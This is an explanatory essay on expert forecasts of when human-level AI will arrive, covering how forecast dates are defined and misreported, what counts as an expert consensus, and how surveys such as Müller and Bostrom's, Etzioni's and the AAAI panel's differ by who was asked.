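# Expert disagreement about AI timelines, and how to tell whether a consensus existed at a given time

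## AI timelines and claims about what experts believed

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing every job that people now do. Researchers have made them since the field began in the 1950s, and today's forecasts come from surveys, forecasting groups, company heads and bloggers. The old forecasts still matter because people arguing about AI often appeal to what earlier experts expected. A common claim is that experts in the 1960s thought human-level AI was twenty years away and were wrong.

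Bostrom (2014) made a similar claim in *Superintelligence*. He wrote that after the invention of computers in the 1940s, people often expected machines with general human intelligence in about twenty years, and that the expected date has since moved one year later each year. "People often expected" could describe a dozen writers or a whole profession. The claim about the 1960s is also vague, because it omits who the experts were, what they expected machines to do, when they held the belief, and how many of them agreed.

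"Experts" in the 1960s might mean the people building AI programs, computer scientists in general, or the few whose remarks are still quoted. The term is still ambiguous today. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers-advice organisation, covers five groups, including the heads of AI companies and two sets of superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting world events). The year by which each group saw a 25% chance of broadly capable AI ranges from 2026 for the company heads to 2047 for one set of superforecasters. These years differ partly because the groups answered at different times and had different machines in mind.

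The date of a belief matters because people change their minds, sometimes quickly. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that intelligent machines would set off an explosion in science in 1978. By 1970 he expected the "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. Muehlhauser (2016) includes both forecasts in a history of AI predictions written for the funder Open Philanthropy. Even the date of a famous prediction can be uncertain. Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years. Muehlhauser dates this prediction to 1960, while the online list *Timeline of AI timelines* puts it under 1965.

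The phrase "experts thought" can describe a near-unanimous field or a loud minority. After reading several histories and tracking down many of the original predictions, Muehlhauser concluded that "some (but not all)" of the earliest AI researchers thought something like human-level AI might take only a couple of decades, which is a good deal weaker than the familiar claim. Researchers also don't all think they share a common view. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked 671 researchers in 2023 how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would outperform people at everything. Of these, 44% said "not much", 46% said a moderate amount and 10% said a lot.

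A complete claim about past opinion therefore says that at date *D*, a share *S* of group *G* expected milestone *M* by year *Y*. *Timeline of AI timelines* contains an example with every part filled in. In March 2016, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni surveyed 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence about "superintelligence", meaning an intellect that surpasses human abilities in various fields. Of the 80 who replied, 67.5% expected it to arrive, but more than 25 years later. Those 80 people may not represent anyone else, but the claim is specific enough for readers to see what they could dispute.

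### Why one year is not enough

A careful forecaster of AI timelines assigns probabilities to many years, but the public usually sees a single year taken from that distribution.

Suppose that at the start of 2027 a researcher gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2032, a 50% chance by the end of 2050 and a 90% chance by the end of 2110. The median date is the year by which the probability reaches 50%, here 2050. The same answers imply a 40% chance of arrival from 2033 to 2050, another 40% from 2051 to 2110, and a 10% chance of arrival after that or never. If human-level AI arrives in 2036, it would be unfair to say the researcher had ruled that out. If it has not arrived by the end of 2050, that is also an outcome the researcher gave a 50% chance. Two colleagues who share this median might give arrival in the next ten years a 2% chance and a 25% chance, and they would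 then have very different reasons to worry.

The median is also different from the mode, the most likely single year. In the example, the chance per year averages about 1.7% up to 2032, 2.2% from 2032 to 2050, and 0.7% over the following sixty years. The most likely year is therefore probably well before 2050. The long tail of late dates makes the median later.

Newspapers misreported how the forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in April 2025, had changed. Astral Codex Ten's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, explained that the median of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already moved to 2028, but that the scenario stayed in 2027 because that was still his most likely year (the mode). By January 2026 his median was December 2030. Several newspapers reported that he had backed away from a confident prediction of 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying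 how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* said that there had been no such confidence, and that the Washington Post had compared the old mode with the new median. That comparison overstates the change by about a year.

A forecast year can also depend on a condition that is easy to miss. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a headline date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, based on a spring 2026 survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing panel of AI specialists. That median date assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and the median expert gave this an 80% chance. If we treat the panel as one forecaster, which is a simplification, the chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and the unconditional median would fall in the later 2050s.

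Most older forecasts lack the numbers needed for even this much arithmetic. *AI timeline predictions* describes a collection of 257 predictions about AI going back to Alan Turing. Even on a generous reading, only 95 of them gave timelines for human-level AI, and very few of those attached a probability to a year.

### What the machines are supposed to do

"Human-level AI", the loosest of the common labels, means AI that matches people across most tasks. Surveys need more precise definitions, so Grace and colleagues use two milestones in their Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the largest survey of AI researchers. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when the same is true for every occupation. Both milestones concern what machines could do, whether or not anyone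 has deployed them.

In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 but of FAOL only by 2116, even though the two sound nearly identical, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a similar gap in the 2016 round, when researchers put HLMI 45 years away and FAOL 122. Grace and colleagues do not know why the forecasts differ so much. Anyone quoting "what AI researchers expect" can therefore find two dates about seventy years apart in the same survey.

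Other authors define the same abbreviations differently. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed much-cited AI scientists about a weaker form of HLMI, which Muehlhauser (2016) describes in a companion report on timelines. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses a third version, limited to mental work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled meaning, and some forecasters don't define it. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" and gives no definition. This led Lee (2026) to ask, in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, how anyone would score the prediction a year later.

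| Label | Who uses it this way | What machines must be able to do | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Grace and colleagues | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 (50%) |
| FAOL | Grace and colleagues | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 (50%) |
| HLMI | Müller and Bostrom, in Muehlhauser | Most professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2050 (50%) |
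| HLMI | AI Futures Project | Every cognitive task, better than humans | 2030 (median) |
| AGI | Forecasting Research Institute | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, better than a 90th-percentile professional, at no more than five times the human cost | 2050 (median, if before 2100) |
| AGI | *State of AI Report 2026*, in Lee | Undefined | 2027 (no probability) |

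These dates are not directly comparable because they refer to different milestones. If reaching one milestone requires having already reached another, the harder one cannot be more probable by any given year. Two people with the same expectations about the future will therefore name different years if one is thinking of robots that can wire a house and the other of software that can write a legal brief. Two forecasters can also both say 2040 but mean different machines and disagree completely.

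Most of the disagreement remains when forecasts of similar milestones are compared. In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They meant AI good enough that a company would rather keep it than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. That date is not directly comparable with the expert panel's 2050, because automating one profession is a much smaller achievement than the panel's AGI. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That standard is at least as high as the panel's, apart from the panel's limit on cost. The panel's experts put only a 25% chance on AGI by 2039, even assuming that it comes this century. Some of the remaining disagreement may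 come from the half-year between the forecasts, since Lifland and colleagues say that the biggest influence on their new dates was a recent estimate, by the evaluation group METR, of how much AI progress at the company Anthropic had sped up.

### What people use these claims for

People mostly cite old timelines to discount new ones. They argue that experts promised human-level AI soon and it did not come, so the dates today's experts give are probably too early as well. The business scholars Jeffrey Funk and Gary Smith made this argument in a 2021 essay for Slate, which The Wire Science reprinted. Their evidence includes a 1954 forecast that translation programs would be perfected within five years, Simon's sentence, and a 1970 magazine quotation that Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, later disowned. Mind Matters' *Failed Prophecies of the Big “AI Takeover” Come at a Cost* (2021)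 retells the essay and concludes that such failures take money and effort away from more promising technology. The website Boys Who Cried AI is a running list of failed predictions in the same spirit.

The strength of this argument depends on who made the failed forecasts and what they predicted, which the familiar claim leaves out. Bostrom points out that some individuals' over-optimism does not show that AI is impossible. Funk and Smith need only the milder conclusion that today's forecasts are too early, but even that depends heavily on whether the field as a whole was wrong or only a few of its most quotable members. It also depends on whether the failed forecasts concerned the same milestone as the current ones, since perfect translation is a much narrower goal than general intelligence. Forecasters can also underestimate progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped.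 Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that most had predicted slower progress than occurred. Anyone who adjusts today's forecasts for the mistakes of the 1960s has to explain why those mistakes deserve more weight than the ones made in 2025.

Claims about past belief also support the charge that somebody ignored a warning. Bostrom writes that the founders of AI believed human-level AI was close, yet for the most part gave no thought to machines going beyond the human level or to the risks of building them, although Good had raised the question of control in 1965. Neglecting the dangers of a machine one expects in twenty years is a serious lapse, and harder to forgive than if one expects it in two centuries. The charge is therefore only as strong as the evidence that the founders, and not just two or three of them, really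 thought the date was near.

Claims about what experts believed are also used to assign credit and blame. In Todd's ranking of whole groups, superforecasters underestimated recent progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is to allow six to eighteen months for what the leaders said would happen within six. Such rankings influence whom people listen to next. Each member also gets credit or blame for the group's record, including members who said something quite different at the time.

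### Where the evidence comes from

Three kinds of evidence can support a claim about past opinion: quotations, surveys and recollections. A quotation is what a named person said or wrote at the time, as with Simon's sentence or Good's guesses. In a survey, someone asks many people the same question and counts the answers; Muehlhauser knew of none on human-level AI before 1972. A recollection is a person's later account of what they or their colleagues used to think. The computer scientist Danny Hillis, for instance, recalled arriving at MIT's AI laboratory as a first-year student in 1974, finding the field in "explosive growth", and thinking that general-purpose intelligence could not be far off.

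## What counts as a consensus

A consensus is agreement on a claim by a certain share of a group at a certain date, with all four specified. Deciding how large the share must be requires a separate rule.

Philosophers disagree about how much agreement a consensus requires. Aviezer Tucker allows no dissent within a community of experts. Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, replies that hardly any agreement in science has ever been complete. A few scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS, yet universities teach that it does and doctors treat patients accordingly, so it would be odd to say that there is no consensus. Miller therefore requires only very wide agreement. His later review, *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, adds that the view should be well institutionalised and its opponents marginal. A forecast of human-level AI could hardly meet that standard, because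 nobody can teach a future date as fact. For AI timelines, it is more practical to ask how many people agreed, and on what.

The same experts can agree on one claim and disagree on a related one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), general-purpose AI should improve across many specialised fields by 2028–2030, but experts disagree about how much and how soon. Reporting only one part of this finding would make it look like either a consensus or a dispute, when it contains both.

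### What people mistake for a consensus

A majority is the result most easily mistaken for a consensus. In Etzioni's survey, 67.5% of respondents expected superintelligence but thought it was more than 25 years away. That is a clear majority, though just short of the 70% that many researchers require for a consensus. The level of agreement also depends on how the claim is worded. If the claim were only that superintelligence would not arrive within 25 years, respondents who answered "never" would also count as agreeing, and the share would rise.

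A survey average isn't a consensus either, although economists often use the word that way. Victor Zarnowitz and Louis Lambros objected in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* (1987) that an average may represent nobody if the forecasts are widely scattered or fall into separate clusters. Any set of answers has a median, however much the answers differ.

Sometimes a view looks like a consensus because nobody disputes it in public. According to John Beatty's history, as retold by Miller, the geneticists who drafted a 1956 report on atomic radiation for the US National Academy of Sciences hid major disagreements about safe doses. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim the subject, and they thought the public would cope badly with scientific uncertainty. A view can also go undisputed because most people have never considered the question. If three people in a profession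 expect human-level AI soon and a thousand have no opinion, the profession has no consensus, even though there is no open dispute.

Prominent people's views get more attention than their number warrants. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared the public forecasts of AI company heads with the views of 339 specialists. The company heads expected human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029. On average, the specialists gave only a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most resemble the study's "rapid" scenario, the one closest to some of those forecasts. The specialists' own impressions of the field were no more reliable. One wrote that there was "wide consensus on the rapid evolution of AI", while another called the rapid scenario "unhinged".

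People can also agree on words while meaning different things. Miller's example is the closing document of a 1994 United Nations conference on population, which delegates from very different countries could accept partly because terms such as "reproductive rights" were open to interpretation. Miller therefore counts an agreement as a consensus only if the parties mean the same things by their key terms and share standards of evidence. Experts could likewise agree on a date for AGI while defining AGI differently.

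### Measuring agreement

Suppose that in early 2027 someone asks two groups of ten experts when human-level AI will arrive. In the first group, everyone gives the same wide forecast, with a median date of 2050. In the second, five people give a median date of 2030 and five give 2070.

| Chance of human-level AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group, each of the ten | 26% | 50% | 74% |
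| Second group, each of the five early experts | 50% | 90% | 98% |
| Second group, each of the five late experts | 2% | 10% | 50% |
| Second group, average of all ten | 26% | 50% | 74% |

The middle date is 2050 in both groups, and the average probabilities are identical, so a reader who saw only the combined forecast could not tell the groups apart. But the first group agrees completely, while nobody in the second has a median date within 19 years of 2050.

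The simplest measure of agreement is the share of the group that accepts a claim. All ten experts in the first group give human-level AI at least a 50% chance by 2050, compared with five in the second. When the year in the claim is close to the median, a small change in that year can change the share a lot. If the year were 2049, the first group's share would drop from 100% to zero, even with the same forecasts. It is therefore worth trying several nearby years before concluding whether a group agrees.

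The interquartile range doesn't require choosing a year. It is the number of years spanned by the experts' median dates after removing the earliest quarter and the latest quarter. The range is zero in the first group and 40 years in the second. But it leaves out the experts at both ends, so it would still be zero if eight experts said 2050 and two said 2030.

Both of these measures reduce each person's forecast to a single number, whereas overlap uses the whole forecast. For two people, overlap is the sum of the smaller of their two probabilities for each period. It is 100% for identical forecasts and zero for forecasts with nothing in common. For an early and a late expert in the second group, the smaller probabilities are 2% up to 2030, 8% for 2031–2050, 8% for 2051–2070 and 2% after that, so their overlap is 20%. Using shorter periods could lower this figure but not raise it. The group's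 ten people form 45 pairs, of which 20 are from the same camp and overlap completely, which brings the average to 56%. No pair is near 56%, so it's better to show the individual pairs than their average.

### Disagreement and uncertainty

The 40-year spread comes from individual uncertainty in the first group and from disagreement in the second. Each person in the first group is unsure whether human-level AI will come nearer to 2030 or to 2070. People in the second group each have a narrower range in mind, but they fall into two camps whose forecasts are 40 years apart.

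Zarnowitz and Lambros call the closeness of different people's forecasts "consensus" and the width of each person's own probability distribution "uncertainty". Either can be high or low without the other. Forecasters may all name the same year with great confidence, or all name it while admitting that they hardly know. They may also name different years, again with or without confidence. If each forecaster counts equally, the total can be divided exactly:

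total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between the people's mean dates

Disagreement between forecasters accounts for none of the total variation in the first group but much of it in the second. Murphy and colleagues attributed 49% of the variation to uncertainty within each forecaster and 51% to disagreement between forecasters, across the questions in their panel that allowed this calculation.

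Most past surveys recorded only one date per person, and readers can mistake closely grouped dates for confident ones. Zarnowitz and Lambros could compare agreement with confidence because American economic forecasters had given both single figures and probabilities in a quarterly survey. They found that the spread of the single figures tended to understate the forecasters' uncertainty. If ten AI researchers in some past year all said "about 2000", that would be good evidence that they agreed on a date, but it would barely support a claim that they were sure of it.

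The distinction also affects what might reduce the spread. More discussion wouldn't help the first group much, because its members already agree and need better evidence. The two camps in the second group might learn something by comparing their reasons, since at least one must be relying on information or assumptions that the other lacks or rejects.

### How much agreement is enough

Researchers who run Delphi studies have had to choose explicit thresholds for consensus. In these studies, experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and often its reasons, and then answer again. Anonymity is meant to stop experts from deferring to senior colleagues, and repetition lets them resolve disagreements that came only from misunderstanding a definition. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used three such rounds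 to survey 272 experts on 24 AI risks.

Medical researchers use the Delphi method most heavily, and their thresholds for consensus vary widely. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, reviewed 287 studies that aimed at consensus. In 81% of them, the researchers defined it as a percentage of experts agreeing. Most chose 70%, 75% or 80%, and the median was 75%, but thresholds ranged from 40% to 100%. Another review, *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, mentions cut-offs as low as 20%.

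With a 20% threshold, five incompatible views could each be the consensus of the same group. Any threshold above one half prevents this, because two incompatible claims can't both have majority support. There is no logical reason to prefer 70% to 80%, and researchers mostly follow precedent. For example, *Defining consensus* (Diamond, Grant and colleagues, 2014) examined 100 Delphi studies and found that the median threshold was 75%. *Global expert consensus on the importance of secondary stroke prevention* then adopted 75% and cited that finding as the reason.

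How researchers ask the question also affects how often a group reaches consensus. Schifano and Niederberger describe an experiment that compared rating scales with three, five and nine points, using a 75% threshold for each. The nine-point scale produced the most consensus and the five-point scale the least, partly because the scales differed in how many points counted as agreement. In another experiment they cite, experts were more likely to move towards the group's opinion after hearing between rounds that more than 75% already shared it. Some of the agreement at the end of a Delphi study may therefore come from the procedure.

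Choosing a threshold after seeing the answers is the more serious problem. Diamond and colleagues found 86 studies that reported a consensus among experts, but only 42 of them had fixed a threshold beforehand. Anyone studying past opinion on AI faces the same problem, because the survey results are already published. The best remedy is to report the share of experts who agreed and say which common thresholds it would pass. For example, "68% agreed, which is short of the usual 70–80%" is more useful than "there was a consensus" or "there was none".

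### "No consensus that AI was near"

"There was a consensus that AI was far" is a much stronger claim than "there was no consensus that AI was near", though the two sound similar. Suppose a consensus requires at least 75% agreement, and "near" and "far" are defined so that nobody can hold both views. There was then no consensus that AI was near if 74% thought it was, or if nobody did. A consensus that AI was far requires at least 75% to have thought it was far. That would rule out a consensus that AI was near, but we can infer almost nothing about how many thought AI was far from the lack of a consensus that it was near.

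A field can lack both a consensus that AI is near and a consensus that it is far in several ways. Its members may be split between the two views. Perhaps 60% say "near" and 40% say they don't know, so there is no consensus even though nobody says "far". Many may expect AI in perhaps 30 years, which they would call neither near nor far. Or they may all agree that the date is very uncertain. Everyone in the first group of ten experts gives human-level AI a 26% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 26% chance of arriving after 2070 or never, so they are unanimous but hold neither view.

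The sentence "experts didn't think AI was near" is literally true of experts who had no opinion. But readers can easily take it to mean that experts expected a long wait, just as "I don't think it will rain" usually means that the speaker expects a dry day.

Formal studies can also mistake a lack of agreement for a consensus against something. *Using the Behaviour Change Wheel and modified Delphi method*, a study of ways to help people keep taking stop-smoking medicines, required 70% agreement on each of six criteria to count a proposal as appropriate. If agreement on any criterion fell below 50%, the study recorded an expert consensus that the proposal was inappropriate. A proposal could receive that label with 49% in favour and everyone else undecided. *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults* handled the problem better, reporting statements that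 fell short of its threshold as a divergence of opinion.

A company founder who warned of imminent AI defied expert opinion only if most experts rejected the claim. The lack of a consensus that AI was near does not show that they did, because experts may have been divided or had no opinion. For the same reason, the lack of a consensus that AI was far does not show that experts thought it could arrive at any moment. A survey could settle both questions by counting the experts on each side and those with no opinion. If 10% said "near", 85% said "far" and 5% didn't know, then the founder defied expert opinion.

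A related mistake is to treat the lack of a consensus as permission to do nothing. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine that 30% of experts say their aeroplane is going to explode and 70% say it won't. These experts have a consensus that the plane is safe if the threshold is 70%, but not if it is 75%. A sensible passenger would stay off in either case, because missing a flight is far less bad than dying. The example shows how to act when experts disagree, but it doesn't settle whether they have a consensus.

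The same reasoning can justify preparing for early AI when only a minority of experts expect it, though the costs need more thought if the precautions are expensive. But a minority view isn't grounds for saying that experts expected early AI. The reasoning also doesn't make the chance of an explosion 30%, because the passenger still has to judge how reliable each side is.

### When agreement is evidence

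A consensus may or may not give other people a reason to believe the claim. To decide, Miller asks what best explains the agreement. The experts may agree because they know something. They may also have been lucky, share a bias they are unlikely to notice, or have agreed for reasons unrelated to truth, as the geneticists did in 1956.

Agreement among experts is stronger evidence when they reached their views independently. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, whose argument Miller discusses, points out that the followers of a guru add nothing to the guru's credibility. A second person's agreement is evidence only to the extent that they would have been less likely to agree if the claim were false. Suppose each expert is twice as likely to endorse a claim when it is true as when it is false, and we start with even odds. One endorsement raises the odds to 2 to 1, and ten independent endorsements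 raise them to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1. If nine of the ten experts are only repeating the first, the odds stay at 2 to 1.

Experts' judgments are usually only partly independent of one another. Zarnowitz and Lambros observe that economic forecasters use much of the same public information and the same techniques, and that many may prefer to stay close to the prevailing view. Even so, simple averages of their forecasts were more accurate over time than most of the individual forecasters, so their errors must have been at least partly independent. Similarly, when AI researchers have learned from the same teachers and watch the same benchmarks, agreement among a hundred of them is probably stronger evidence than the opinion of one, but much weaker than agreement among a hundred independent experts.

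Miller points out that independent judgments aren't always better, because people who criticise each other's arguments may reach a better conclusion than they would have alone. Other philosophers, including Miriam Solomon, cite evidence that discussion can push groups towards extremes, and would rather combine judgments that people formed separately. This is a reason for a Delphi study to publish its first-round answers along with the last, so that readers can see what participants thought before they saw the group's view and which opinions they still held afterwards.

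Tucker thinks that when a large and varied group agrees without coercion, and no shared bias or interest could account for the agreement, knowledge is the most likely explanation. Solomon and Miller object that different biases can lead to the same conclusion. One AI researcher might predict early success to attract funding, another out of enthusiasm, and a third because a favourite novel made it seem natural. A large and varied group could agree for such reasons, and its agreement would have little to do with evidence.

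Miller therefore wants shared meanings, varied evidence and varied people. Varied evidence is not enough by itself, because tobacco companies could pay for several different kinds of study that all find passive smoking harmless. Agreement among AI company heads about timelines raises a similar worry. They see the next generation of systems before anyone else, which is a reason to listen to them, but as 80,000 Hours notes, they also have money to raise and products to promote. If they all say "within five years", that shared incentive could explain much of the agreement.

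Agreement is harder to dismiss when it spans groups with different training and incentives. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences, rarely statistically significant, between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists. A bias specific to one profession is therefore unlikely to explain the panel's typical forecast. That forecast could still reflect news and assumptions common to all four groups, and members of each group may disagree widely even when the groups' typical forecasts are similar.

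## Which experts are asked, and why they give different dates

Groups that formed around their members' views on AI differ more from one another than the professions in Murphy and colleagues' panel did. A survey's headline date can depend on which group gave the most responses.

### Four groups in 2012 and 2013

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey that people still cite as evidence that experts expected human-level AI around 2040. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence, in the weaker sense of AI that can do most jobs as well as a typical person.

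They asked four groups. The first had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller organised. Most were theorists, and many doubted claims of easy progress. The second had just attended two AGI conferences in Oxford, where the typical participant did technical work and thought the field should return to its original goal of general intelligence. The third was the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, whose members are published researchers. The fourth was the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, who were older than the average academic and often American.

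| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most-cited authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All answers together | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

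The median date for all the answers is 2040, but only the AGI conference group had a median that early. The medians for the other three groups were 2048 or 2050. People from the AGI conferences made up 20% of those invited but 42% of those who answered, so they pulled the combined date towards their own. Averaging the four groups' medians, so that each group counts equally, gives 2047. Müller and Bostrom wrote "2040-50" in their conclusion, but the single year 2040 is easier to quote. The blog Slate Star Codex later complained that the survey had oversampled experts at "weird futurist conferences".

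Seven to ten years is a small gap for a forecast this uncertain. The groups disagreed much more about what would happen next. The AGI group gave a median 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass humans within 30 years of reaching the human level, while the most-cited authors gave 50%. On average, the AGI group put the chance of an "existential catastrophe" at 24%, and the most-cited authors put it at 8%. The two groups also had different technologies in mind. In the AGI group, 46% considered whole brain emulation (copying a human brain in software) among the most promising approaches, but none of the most-cited authors did.

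Some of the people who might have given the latest dates refused to take part. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI who had given a keynote talk at the 2011 conference, called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". To check whether such refusals had skewed the results, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random from two of the groups and pressed them by email. Three answered. Two were most-cited authors, who gave earlier dates than was usual for their group. The third, from the philosophy conference, gave a 50% date 55 years later than that group's median. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but they admitted that the sample was too small for confidence. Because 25 of the 28 still didn't answer, we can learn almost nothing from the check about people like Dreyfus.

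The medians also leave out everyone who ticked "never". Seven people did so for the 50% chance and 28 for the 90% chance. Counting those 28 would have moved the median date for the 90% chance from 2075 to a later year.

Earlier polls that Müller and Bostrom collected differ even more sharply. In 2006, organisers of a Dartmouth College meeting for the field's fiftieth anniversary asked for the earliest date when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 50 said it would take more than 50 years and another 50 said it would never happen. Three years later, 21 participants at an AGI conference gave median dates of 2040 for passing the Turing test (holding a conversation that a judge can't tell from a human's) and 2045 for doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize. The questions were different, but their wording and three years of progress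 seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. Much of it probably comes from differences in who attended the two meetings.

### Etzioni's poll and the reply

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought that Bostrom had relied on the wrong experts. In 2016 he sent a poll to fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), who earn the title through a long record of significant contributions. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the poll asked only when we would achieve superintelligence. Of those who answered, 67.5% chose "more than 25 years", 25% chose never, 7.5% chose 10–25 years and nobody chose the next 10 years.

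Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He therefore counted 92.5% of the fellows as not expecting superintelligence in the foreseeable future, and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity. MIT Technology Review published his article and then a reply by the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

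Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that Etzioni had asked experts only for a date and had inferred from it whether they saw a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and was one of the best-known people warning about the danger. Someone can expect a catastrophe in 40 years and think that preparing for it will take most of that time. Müller and Bostrom had asked about harm directly, and more than half of the most-cited authors who replied gave at least a 15% chance that the long-run effect would be bad or extremely bad. Their survey is better evidence than Etzioni's of whether experts saw a threat, although only 29 of these authors replied, so "more than half" may mean as few as 15 people.

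Dafoe and Russell also argued that the two surveys agreed about dates. In 2013, the most-cited authors' median answers were a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2050 and a 50% chance of much more capable machines within 30 years after that. Someone who gave those answers would almost certainly have ticked "more than 25 years", meaning after 2041, in the 2016 survey. The surveys looked contradictory because Bostrom's readers had seen "2040" and Etzioni's had seen "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

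The last dated option in Etzioni's poll had no upper limit, so a fellow who expected superintelligence in 2042 and one who expected it in 2500 gave the same answer. Dafoe and Russell observed that a headline saying 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable would have been equally accurate. In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work but did not concede the argument about the survey.

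### Groups asked since 2024

Etzioni and Russell later sat on a panel of 24 senior researchers that the AAAI's president convened to assess the state of the field. For its report, AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people. Of these, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in company research, and about a fifth were students. In the best-known result, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

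That figure is about a method and doesn't imply a date. A respondent could doubt that scaling would be enough and still expect someone to find the missing idea within five years. The phrase "current AI approaches" is also broad. In a news story, TechSpot narrowed it to adding more computing power and data to current models, which leaves out improvements in how developers train and use those models. The 76% may also come from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. For example, only slightly more than 55% answered the questions on reasoning.

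The respondents mostly had academic jobs, which may have affected their answers. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025, about what would happen if AI took over AI research. Seven worked at the leading AI companies, four had left them, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI gets very good at programming and then at AI research, but they disagreed about what would follow and when. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

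Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the sample was too selective to show that 80% of AI researchers think so. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found many of them by searching for papers on subjects such as "recursive self-improvement". Ten of the 25 came through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. The interviewers asked participants to suggest people who disagreed with them, which probably widened the range of views. But people who consider the whole subject silly rarely write papers about it or give up an hour to discuss it. The study is more useful for learning what arguments researchers make than for estimating how many accept them.

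An even more selected group gave much earlier dates. Before a February 2026 summit on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), the organisers asked attendees when AI would be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median date was 2033, half of the dates fell between 2031 and 2036, and none was later than 2045. In the broad 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast for automating every occupation was 2116. Part of that gap comes from the word "every" and part from the two years between the surveys, but the respondents were also very different. When a critic complained that the organisers had chosen guests largely for their shared outlook, one of the people who ran the survey agreed that this was fair for an event about existential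 risk.

The largest of the recent surveys deliberately did not ask for dates. In summer 2024, researchers at University College London invited 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online, and analysed answers from 4,260 of them. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that surveys asking researchers for predictions treat them as if they had privileged access to the future, and hide the uncertainty and diversity that are normal in science. So they asked an open question instead: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the replies into about fifty categories. Malicious use was the most common, at 11%, and only 3% named existential risk.

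The objection is right about many headlines, which give only a median. Asking only for dates also hides how many researchers think the question is worth asking. But researchers who ask for predictions can publish the full range of answers, which shows how diverse they are. An open question can also miss concerns that respondents don't rank first. The 3% includes only people who put existential risk first, and a researcher who worries most about fraud may still think extinction has a 10% chance. O'Donovan and colleagues infer that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. Like Etzioni, they asked one question and drew a conclusion about another. The result also can't be used to get a timeline, because a person's greatest worry about AI does not reveal when they expect it to match humans.

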